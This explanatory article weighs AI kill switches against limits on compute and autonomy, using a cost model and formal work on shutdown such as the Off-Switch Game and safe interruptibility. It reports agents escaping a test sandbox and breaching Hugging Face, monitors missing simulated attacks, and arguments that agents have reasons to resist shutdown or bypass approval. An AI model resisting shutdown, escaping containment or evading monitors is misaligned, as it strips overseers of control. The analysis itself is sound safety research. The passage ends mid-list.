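# Kill switches and compute limits for AI: does shutting a system off protect more than restricting it?

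## What it means to stop an AI system and what it means to limit one

The operator of an AI system has two broad ways to keep it from doing damage. One is to have a way to halt it, usually called a kill switch or an off-switch. The other is to restrict the system from the start, by giving it less computing power, running it more slowly, or requiring a person's approval for some of its actions. Factories have long used emergency stops on machinery, and in July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. In September, the heads of several AI companies backed calls to slow AI development.

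Which approach protects more depends partly on what there is to stop, so it helps to know how an AI model runs.

### How a hosted model runs

To train a model, a developer runs a huge body of data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable and usually the most expensive of their time, often keep that file to themselves. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot switch off the copies.

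The developer of a hosted model, or a cloud company working for it, loads copies of the model's weights onto chips in data centres, often many copies in several buildings. Users have no direct access to the weights. They send requests through an account, or a firm's software sends them using a secret key, and one of the copies computes each reply. This step, called inference, uses chips and electricity every time. Stopping the chips stops the replies, but the file of weights remains and the operator can load it again.

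In an agent, software around the model treats the model's output as an instruction to use a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the result back so that the model can choose its next step. This loop needs passwords, access tokens and network connections. It often runs on a customer's machines while the model runs in the developer's data centre, so either organisation can interrupt the agent. The customer can withdraw a password or end the session, and the developer can close the account or stop the model's copies. The owner of the data centre building can also cut the power. None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done on somebody else's computer.

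### The four controls

A **kill switch** is a means of halting an AI system quickly in an emergency, whether through software, access, network or power. Researchers' definitions differ slightly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes mechanisms that let organisations rapidly shut down processes they believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a test of whether such switches work, requires the switch to halt the task before any harmful action completes. A switch that only limits the damage would therefore meet the CSET definition but fail this stricter standard.

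*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* also draws on industrial engineering for the idea that the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings, not the process itself, as with the emergency stop on a lathe. This is true of only some AI switches. Cutting the power needs no cooperation from the model, whereas a message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent acts on it. The paper distinguishes external switches from internal ones, which alter the agent's weights, instructions or training and so need privileged access to the model.

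A **compute limit on training** caps the computing power a developer may use to make a model. The rationale is that much of the past decade's progress came from larger training runs, so a smaller run should produce a less capable model. A **compute limit on running** caps the computing power used to run a trained model (inference). It can restrict the number of copies, the speed of each copy or the computing time for each task. It affects how well a model performs as well as how much work it does, because recent models give better answers when they can use more computation on a problem.

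An **autonomy limit** is a rule on what a system may do without human approval, where it may act, or which tools it may use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of agents on the market, sorts products into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user is an operator and the agent helps on demand. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, whom the agent contacts only when something blocks it. At the highest, the user is an observer with no means of involvement. The index also records which actions need explicit approval, whether one approval covers everything that follows, and whether the user can withdraw it. A user who gives lasting approval to run commands in a folder may not remember, days later, how much that approval allows.

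| Control | When it acts | What it acts on | Cost when nothing is wrong | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | After a warning | A running system, or its access, network or power | Building, testing and staffing it | Yes, by restarting, though lost work and earlier damage remain |
| Compute limit on training | Before the model exists | The size of the training run | Abilities that the model never gains | Only by training again, which takes weeks or months |
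| Compute limit on running | All the time | Copies, speed, or computing time per task | Slower or poorer answers, or fewer users | Yes, quickly, if spare chips exist |
| Autonomy limit | At each restricted action | Permissions and tools | Waiting, reviewers' time, and tasks nobody can hand over | Yes, by changing a setting |

The fourth column shows the *standing loss*, the usefulness lost every day because a control is in place. Most of the loss from a kill switch is instead *activation loss*, which occurs when somebody uses the switch, including in a false alarm. A kill switch also has a *response time*, the time from the start of the harm to an effective stop, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. A compute limit has no response time because it is already in force when the trouble starts.

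How disruptive a shutdown is depends heavily on the *fallback*, the weaker model, older version or manual process that takes over. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, lists this handover as one of the difficulties of shutdown and gives driving as an example. An operator can restart a driving system the next day with the model intact, but a car on the motorway needs something to steer it immediately. For limits on autonomy, which the paper calls override protocols, it identifies the main difficulty as balancing efficiency against safety.

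### One coding agent under each control

Suppose a company has 200 programmers who use an AI agent that runs on a hosted model. The agent reads their code, writes changes, runs the tests and can reach the live customer database. It misreads a clean-up task and starts deleting tables of customer records, one a minute. People need twenty minutes to notice, decide what to do and act.

If the company has only a kill switch, the agent works at full strength until that afternoon, and the company loses twenty tables. Any further loss depends on how much the switch shuts off. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent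 needs. Halting the session would end the deletions without disturbing the other programmers, while halting the account would send all 200 back to writing code by hand or with whatever older tool the company has kept.

If a limit halved the agent's running speed, the agent would delete ten tables in the same twenty minutes, provided that slower deletion did not take longer to notice. Saving the other ten would mean slower work for the company on every ordinary day.

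An autonomy limit could prevent all of the deletions. If the agent may edit code freely but needs a person's approval to change the live database, it can't delete anything there until someone approves. Legitimate changes must also wait, including urgent repairs in the middle of the night. And a reviewer who has approved forty harmless requests that day may well approve a harmful one next, in which case the limit has delayed work without preventing the damage.

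The training limit differs from the other measures in that the programmers would never see it operate. They would have a less capable agent, which fails at some harder tasks but might not delete fewer tables, since weaker models misread instructions more often. A training limit is relevant to harms that require great ability, such as finding an unknown flaw in the database software and using it to get around the approval rule.

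### Where a limit becomes a stop

Actual controls do not always fit these definitions. *Throttling* means slowing a running system or cutting its share of computing power without stopping it, but a system throttled far enough is effectively stopped. Blocking one user completely stops the system for that user but only slightly restricts the service as a whole. If the block lasts a year, most people would call it a rule about who may use the system.

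Some proposals would both limit an AI system and provide a way to stop it. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes metered running, in which a licence allows a certain amount of training or inference before the user needs new permission. If the increments are small, whoever issues the licences can turn a model off by withholding the next one. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested something similar for individual chips in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. "Every minute, some message must come in," Nitzberg said, and without it the chip does not operate. Nobody would notice this limit in normal use, but the same mechanism could stop the chip in an emergency.

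A more useful way to tell the controls apart may be by what happens if nobody acts. With an ordinary kill switch, the system keeps running. With an approval rule, the action never happens, and with a metered licence, the system runs until its allowance is used up. OpenAI changes this default partway through an incident. According to Axios, when the company's automated monitor flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

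Lawmakers have not drawn a sharp line between stopping and limiting an AI system either. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have regulators consider a single list of increasingly severe measures, known as *graduated controls*, which are throttling the system, disabling a capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. Regulators would also consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the weights, so even a shutdown could be reversed.

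Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET make the most systematic case that the term "the kill switch" is misleading because it implies there is only one. They place possible interventions at several levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Different people have the technical means to carry out a shutdown at each level, and they need not be the developer. Each level also offers both narrow and broad options. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down completely.

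The wider an intervention is, the more bystanders it disrupts, so Feldgoise and colleagues match the intervention to the incident. Filtering an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, by organisations that have to coordinate. Before ordering an intervention, responders need to know where the incident originates, what the least disruptive mechanism for ending it is, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. Finding this out takes time, which counts towards the response time just as much as the shutdown itself.

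An AI system can also be stopped without a purpose-built switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that 241 ended in a stop. It sorted those stops into five mechanisms, and technical kill switches built into the system were the least common.

### The two rival claims

Supporters of kill switches argue that a switch, unlike a limit, need not reduce what a system can do, because it sits unused until something goes wrong. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, went further in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and he predicted that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and sell them into higher-stakes markets. On this view, a switch makes a system more useful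 because customers give more work to a system they know they can stop. The bill's Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said in the same announcement that AI should keep advancing.

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the idea on a far larger scale in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He defined an off-switch as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose strenuous restrictions on AI development. He argued that building that capacity does not mean shutting development down.

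The opposing claim is that only limits prevent harm, because a switch acts after the trouble has begun. The twenty deleted tables are an everyday example. The problem is more serious if a system resists shutdown, and a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that if we wait for dangerous capability to appear before shutting a system down, it may be too late to keep the system from preventing its own shutdown. Conitzer's remedy is an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. In response to the same worry, *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes global limits on the computing power used for training and inference, so that systems nobody could stop are never built.

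Many people support parts of both approaches. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Aguirre backed an off-switch built into the hardware and also opposed building highly superhuman AI at all. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI calls for both a cap on computing power and shutdown procedures with regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months.

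Both parts of the premise that switches are cheap and limits expensive are disputed. ControlAI holds that its cap would leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected, though it does not show how it arrived at the figure. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that controls built into chips could impose considerable costs on American chipmakers and raise the price of computing worldwide. They would also make users at home and abroad worry that the US government could shut down their computing on its own authority, which could drive customers away from American chips even if the switch were never used.

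## When a late stop beats an early limit: a model of costs and timing

Nobody has good figures for what kill switches and limits cost in AI, or for how much harm they prevent. We can still use simple arithmetic with invented numbers to compare the importance of these unknowns. The two that matter most are how fast the harm grows compared with the response, and how often the switch works when needed.

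### The response has to be faster than the harm

A kill switch helps only if the response is complete before the harm becomes serious. Turning the system off may take seconds even when the earlier steps of the response take days. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that these steps can overlap, and that an automatic shutdown can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

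In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the relevant activity began on July 8, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures the next day. The response therefore took twelve days, eleven of them before detection, but the harm was done within five, so a quicker off-switch would have changed almost nothing.

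OpenAI now aims to be much faster. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the agent. That makes about an hour in total from detection, which may come long after the harm begins.

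A kill switch that works perfectly can still be used too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. One hazard it identifies is a kill command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. This can happen when the company's decision process delays staff who have seen the danger, or when a warning sits in a queue and doesn't reach staff in time.

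### Expected costs in one year

Suppose a system is worth $100 million a year to its owner. Without any control, it has a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of $1,000 million. The expected loss is 10% of $1,000 million, or $100 million a year, so on average the harm cancels out the system's value. The figures that follow are in millions of dollars a year.

The owner could install a kill switch, which costs 5 a year in upkeep and false alarms. It works 80% of the time, but it stops the system a little late, so 10% of the harm still happens. The other 20% of the time, all of the harm happens. The expected share of the harm that still happens is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28, and the expected cost is 5 + (0.28 × 100) = 33.

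Alternatively, the owner could adopt a limit, such as an approval rule or a slower running speed. The limit costs 15 a year in lost usefulness and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 4%. Nothing stops an incident once it starts, so the expected cost is 15 + (0.04 × 1,000) = 55. With both controls, incidents are rarer and the switch reduces the harm from those that remain, so the expected cost is 5 + 15 + (0.28 × 40) = 31.2.

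The late stop beats the early limit, and adding the limit to the switch lowers the cost by only 1.8. This result depends on the harm building up slowly. If it builds up evenly over 100 hours, 10% of it happens before a ten-hour response is complete. If the same harm takes just under 17 hours, 60% happens in that time. The limit still costs 55, but the switch now costs 73 and the combination 47.2.

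| Control | Slow harm: a working switch leaves 10% | Fast harm: a working switch leaves 60% | Harm complete before any stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kill switch | 33 | 73 | 105 |
| Limit | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Both | 31.2 | 47.2 | 60 |

The comparison can be written more generally. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an incident, *L* the loss, *s* how often the switch works and *r* the share of harm that a working switch leaves. The share that gets through is then *m* = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). If the switch costs *u* a year, and the limit costs *c* and lowers the chance to *q*, the switch is cheaper when

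*u* + *mpL* < *c* + *qL*.

With the numbers above, this is true as long as less than half of the harm gets through. The switch's cost, *u*, hardly matters, since it could rise from 5 to 27 before the limit cost less in the slow case. Reliability matters much more, because the switch has to work at least 56% of the time even against slow harm.

Real switches may not manage this, because people rarely stop a problem they haven't noticed. Axios reports on a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6, using 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time. If a switch worked 50% of the time, its expected cost in the slow case would be 60, slightly worse than the limit. But Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary accidents may be easier to spot.

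Gradual deterioration may be harder to detect. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated a monitor that watches for a rise in a system's failure rate. When the rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, after an average of 55 tasks. When the rate rose only to 8%, it raised the alarm in 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) gives the example of a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the firm moves into a new group of customers. The model still answers every application on time, so monitoring designed to detect outages shows nothing wrong.

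### Buying time by slowing the system

Throttling can make a kill switch work when it would otherwise be used too late. Suppose an attack takes six hours and the response takes ten. The stop comes four hours after the attack ends, and the money spent on the switch is wasted. If the system runs at a quarter of its normal speed, the attack takes 24 hours, and the same ten-hour response stops it with 14 hours to spare.

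How much throttling saves depends on when the damage occurs. An attack that does nothing harmful until its last step would fail completely. If the damage builds up evenly, 10/24 of it, or 42%, happens before the stop. In the cost model, throttling would then cut the expected cost of relying on the switch from 105 to about 58. The slowdown would be worth up to about 47 a year, but running at a quarter speed all year could easily cost more.

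The cheaper option is to throttle only when something looks suspicious. If the slowdown starts after *h* hours, the attack finishes after 24 − 3*h* hours, so the throttle must begin within 4 hours and 40 minutes for a ten-hour response to arrive before the attack finishes. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends a low threshold for mild measures and a high threshold for severe ones such as shutdown. The mild measures include caps on the number of prompts a model accepts or calls it makes to outside services. The paper also suggests exempting safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, from general caps.

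However, slowing the system may also slow detection, so throttling mainly gives people more time to decide and act. The monitor in deVadoss's simulation needed 55 tasks to detect a large problem, and at a quarter of the speed those tasks take four times as long. If this kind of detection takes two of the ten hours in the example, it would take eight at the slower speed, and the whole response would take 16. The response would still finish before a 24-hour attack did, but two-thirds of any evenly spread damage would already have happened.

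### Does a switch leave functionality intact?

An unused switch has a lower standing cost than a limit in the narrow sense that it takes no ability away from the system, while the limit in the example costs its users 15 every year. The claim is weaker once the standing cost includes everything that keeps the switch usable.

The cost of a kill switch includes monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If inference for the example system cost 30 a year, monitoring alone would cost 6, more than the whole allowance for upkeep and false alarms. A company might want much of this monitoring anyway to check that its limits hold, so not all of the expense should be counted as a cost of the switch.

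A fallback can cost far more. Shelby argues that a fallback is not a control if it exists only on paper. Staff have to be available, remember how to do the work without AI, and practise often enough to stay competent. But a common reason for buying the system is to employ fewer people. If 40 of the system's 100 comes from replacing a help desk, and a workable fallback means keeping staff who cost 24 a year, the switch costs 57 against slow harm and the limit is cheaper. However, a company that can't tolerate ordinary outages needs this fallback with or without a kill switch, so the extra cost of the switch is again small.

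Trust could raise or lower the cost. Mark Beall's comparison with car brakes assumes that customers will give more work to a system they can stop. That seems plausible when the customer controls the switch, but less so when a foreign government does. Castro pointed out that American policymakers would be outraged if other countries put such controls into products used in the United States. If 5% of the example system's business went elsewhere, the loss would equal the whole budget for the switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the related worry that hackers or a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other people's systems.

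Technical methods for making agents accept shutdown may also reduce their performance. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this "safety tax" has been high.

Limits may cost less than the example assumes. *Taking control* (2023), like ControlAI, expected a cap on computing power to leave most AI development largely unhindered. Even if a limit cost nothing, it would leave an expected loss of 40 in the example, compared with 33 for the switch when harm is slow. A free limit would still be well worth adding to the switch, because using both would reduce the expected loss to 16.2.

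### The cost of pressing the button

deVadoss gives a simple rule for when stopping a system that has started to go wrong is worth the activation cost. Count each failed task as a loss of 1. If the system now fails at rate *p*₁, the fallback fails at rate *p*f, and using the fallback costs an extra *f* per task, stopping pays only if *f* is less than *p*₁ − *p*f.

In his simulations, the system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks, while the fallback failed 1% of the time. Stopping on an alarm cut the average number of failures from about 220 to 41. It lowered the total cost when the fallback cost 0.15 per task but raised it when the fallback cost 0.20. The break-even cost is 0.19, which is the system's failure rate after the jump minus the fallback's (0.20 − 0.01). Judged by failures alone, both stops would have looked successful. The rule treats all failures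 as equally bad, so it suits a help desk better than a system that might cause one enormous loss.

A false alarm costs as much as a justified stop but prevents no harm. A system worth 100 a year is worth about 0.27 a day, so ten false alarms that each stop it for a day cost 2.7 if there is no fallback. A single stoppage of nearly three weeks would use up the whole allowance of 5. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that two Anthropic models were offline for that long in June 2026 after a US export order. Lieu complained that the government had no options in that case between doing nothing and a full shutdown. Throttling a system or blocking one function makes a false alarm less costly.

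Owners are also slower to stop a system when stopping it would do more harm. O'Brien and colleagues listed reasons for a developer to hesitate, including lost revenue, reputational damage, breached service contracts and customers moving to less cautious competitors. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. They were concerned that companies would be less willing to pull models that many customers had built into their own products. Sienicki and Sienicki made the same point about essential services, where an organisation can still have the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but no workable way to do without it.

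The model should treat an owner's reluctance to use the switch as lower reliability. If the switch would work 80% of the time but the owner would use it in only half of those cases, its expected cost against slow harm rises from 33 to 69, well above the limit's 55. This is a problem for Beall's argument. The more work customers give a system because it has a switch, the more they lose when it stops, and the harder it becomes to order a stop.

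Even when there are no customers to protect, staff may judge a warning too mild to justify a stop. On June 27, eleven days before the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious behaviour in an earlier test run. The staff on call investigated and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Companies may have assigned that job internally without saying so.

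Several changes would make the owner less reluctant to shut the system off. Contracts can exempt emergency shutdowns from uptime promises, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. An automatic trigger takes the decision out of the owner's hands but causes more false alarms. A regulator could control the switch instead and compensate the company for a needless stop. The regulator would not lose revenue from stopping the system, but it would probably know less about what was going wrong.

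### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harm is complete as soon as it happens. If a thief copies a model's weights, the stolen copy will still run even if the developer shuts down every copy in its own data centres. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose developers still control access. The table's last column shows that using a switch after this kind of harm is slightly worse than having no control, because the owner still pays for the switch. The limit costs 55 regardless of speed.

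A switch can still help if a warning sign triggers it before the harm occurs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable capability levels, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, that would trigger a required response such as a halt. People could then stop a system before it copied itself. But they would also stop systems that had caused no harm and might never cause any, so this kind of switch has many of the same drawbacks as a limit.

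Even when the possible loss is larger, the speed of the harm still decides whether the switch or the limit is better. If the possible loss were ten times as big, 10,000, and the harm were slow, the switch would cost 285, the limit 415 and both together 132. All three exceed the 100 a year that the system is worth, so the owner would do better not to run it. With the chances used here, that becomes true once the possible loss passes about 7,100. Anyone who expects losses on that scale has a reason to keep the system from being built, even with a switch.

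Yearly averages are also misleading when a loss is permanent. A 4% chance each year adds up to about a one in three chance over ten years, compared with 65% for the uncontrolled system. So a limit of this strength gives people time to find something better, but it doesn't make the system safe to run indefinitely.

### Limits that fail unnoticed

The case for limits assumes that they keep working. If the limit in the example stopped having any effect, its owner would still pay 15 a year but face the full expected loss of 100. Even if the limit only weakened, the switch would become the better choice against fast harm once the yearly chance of an incident rose from 4% to 5.8%.

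Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, reviewers face more and more code written by AI, and a new model arrives before anyone has adjusted the safeguards designed for the old one. They derived these patterns from public documents, not from observation inside a company. But the isolation of OpenAI's test environment, which limited where agents could act, failed before the July intrusion. OpenAI's technical report dates one successful route to the internet to May 26, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

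Switches can also deteriorate unnoticed, but a drill will show whether a switch still stops the system. Checking a limit is harder because a day can pass without an incident whether or not the limit still holds, so someone has to try to break it.

The same pressures can weaken both controls at once. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the people who set an agent's permissions also set the thresholds for alerts, and that they are under pressure to relax both to get faster work and fewer interruptions. The figure of 31.2 for the combined controls does not account for this. It is based on the assumption that the switch works as often on incidents that get past the limit as on any others, though those incidents may well be the hardest to detect. If the switch worked on less than 75% of them, instead of 80%, the combination would cost more than the switch alone when harm is slow. When harm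 is fast, the combination costs less than the limit alone as long as the switch works on at least 32% of them.

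## Formal results on agents that accept being switched off

In the cost model, a kill switch fails because staff are slow or equipment is faulty. A capable agent could also make it fail if the agent can interfere with the switch and has a reason to. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such an agent with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so people alone decide whether it stops. This is less certain for an agent that has a command line and understands what its off-switch does.

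A developer could limit an agent's autonomy by withholding the tools it would need to resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution*, Thornley argues that this would be difficult and would make agents less useful, because they also rely on web browsers, text channels and an understanding of the world to do their work. The alternative is to remove the motive to resist, and several researchers have tried to prove what that would require and how much usefulness would be lost.

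### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." When researchers write that an agent wants or prefers something, they mean only that it acts as if it did.

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for an agent that accepts correction. Nayebi (2025) restates their criteria in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, and creates only agents that also respect shutdown. It must otherwise pursue its ordinary goal, which rules out a program that does nothing until somebody switches it off.

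Researchers disagree about how common the motive to resist shutdown would be. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved in 2023 that when an agent faces a new situation where one option leads to shutdown and many others don't, most sets of goals that fit its behaviour in training favour staying on. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any of these sets. Thorstad objects that training teaches general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never met an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

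These objections weaken the claim that almost any agent would resist being switched off, but they don't give a developer reason to assume that a particular agent won't.

### Learning as if nobody had pressed the button

Even a switch that always works can affect what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. Suppose fetching a box earns a reward of 1 and sorting earns 0.6. If half the trips end in a shutdown and earn nothing, fetching is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It becomes less useful and learns to avoid the place where people shut it down.

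Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, during which it follows a substitute policy such as standing still. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if what it learns still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any substitute policy, while the chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards certainty over time.

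Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, already has this property. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The estimate uses the best next action regardless of what the agent actually does next. If a person makes the robot stand still, its estimate still assumes that it could have carried on.

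A related method called Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced that action. Interruptions therefore lower its estimates. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, one option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, while another gives 1 but leads to where people can interrupt the agent. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 and no interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent chooses the first. The designer corrects this by having Sarsa update its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

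Any bias that interruption introduces into the learned behaviour then disappears in the long run, although the proof doesn't establish how soon. The agent still loses any reward it would have earned while it was stopped. It must also keep exploring every situation, so pressing the button can't always work early in training, which would be a serious drawback for a robot near a cliff.

The result has other limits. The proof assumes that the designers specified the right reward. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the methods developers commonly use to train language models with rewards. When there are several agents, interrupting one can change what the whole group learns, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses. Finally, although an agent that acts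 as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to disable the button, it also has no reason to protect it.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a way to give an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their agent tries to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

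Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Agent's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time | +8 on average | −2 on average | 4 |

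Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never does worse by waiting for the decision of a person who always judges correctly, because that person blocks an action only when it would do harm. The agent does strictly better by waiting if it is unsure whether the action is good.

If the person errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely to be good than bad, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good would wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

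An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off-switch. However, an agent that is wrongly 99% sure of itself would ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

In this example, the switch makes the agent more useful, raising the expected value from 2 to 6. This suggests that a switch need not reduce what a system can do, at least when the person knows something the agent doesn't. But the game doesn't include the value of the person's time. If each request took time worth 4, the gain would disappear. Also, an agent that proposes an action and waits is more like one that needs approval to act than one with an emergency stop.

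A designer could make the agent defer more often by making it less sure of what people want than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the agent's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced. Value fell more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from, which suggests that a general-purpose agent would lose more value under this approach than a simple one.

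### When the agent misjudges the person

The argument assumes that the agent understands the person reasonably well. When someone presses the button, the agent's action may have been bad or the person may have made a mistake, and the agent can't tell which from the press alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions. It conjectures that agents will usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference in training could make it stable.

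In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey objects to relying on the agent's beliefs at all. People most need an off-switch when they have made a serious design error, and that error may be in the beliefs that are supposed to make the agent defer. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify and which would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong. He thought such a module could be compatible with the theory behind the Off-Switch Game.

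Another reply makes the model of the person more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any agent beliefs and any pattern of human error. It shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics, though the agent still needs the right values for them.

An agent with private information may prefer to act without waiting for approval, even when the person reasons perfectly. Suppose the agent has run a test and knows that a change is worth +10, while the person knows only that such changes lose 1 on average. The person would block it, so the agent expects 0 from waiting and 10 from acting. Telling the person about the test would help if the agent reports truthfully and the person believes it. But Nayebi cites the finding from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that giving the person more information, or the agent less,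 can weaken the agent's incentive to wait. The person can infer something about what the agent has seen from its decision to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the agent in their game can learn what the person wants only by waiting. If it could learn this some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

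Thornley asks what an agent will do if it can influence whether the button is pressed. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. His first theorem assumes the following:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes better.
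- Moving probability between outcomes it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
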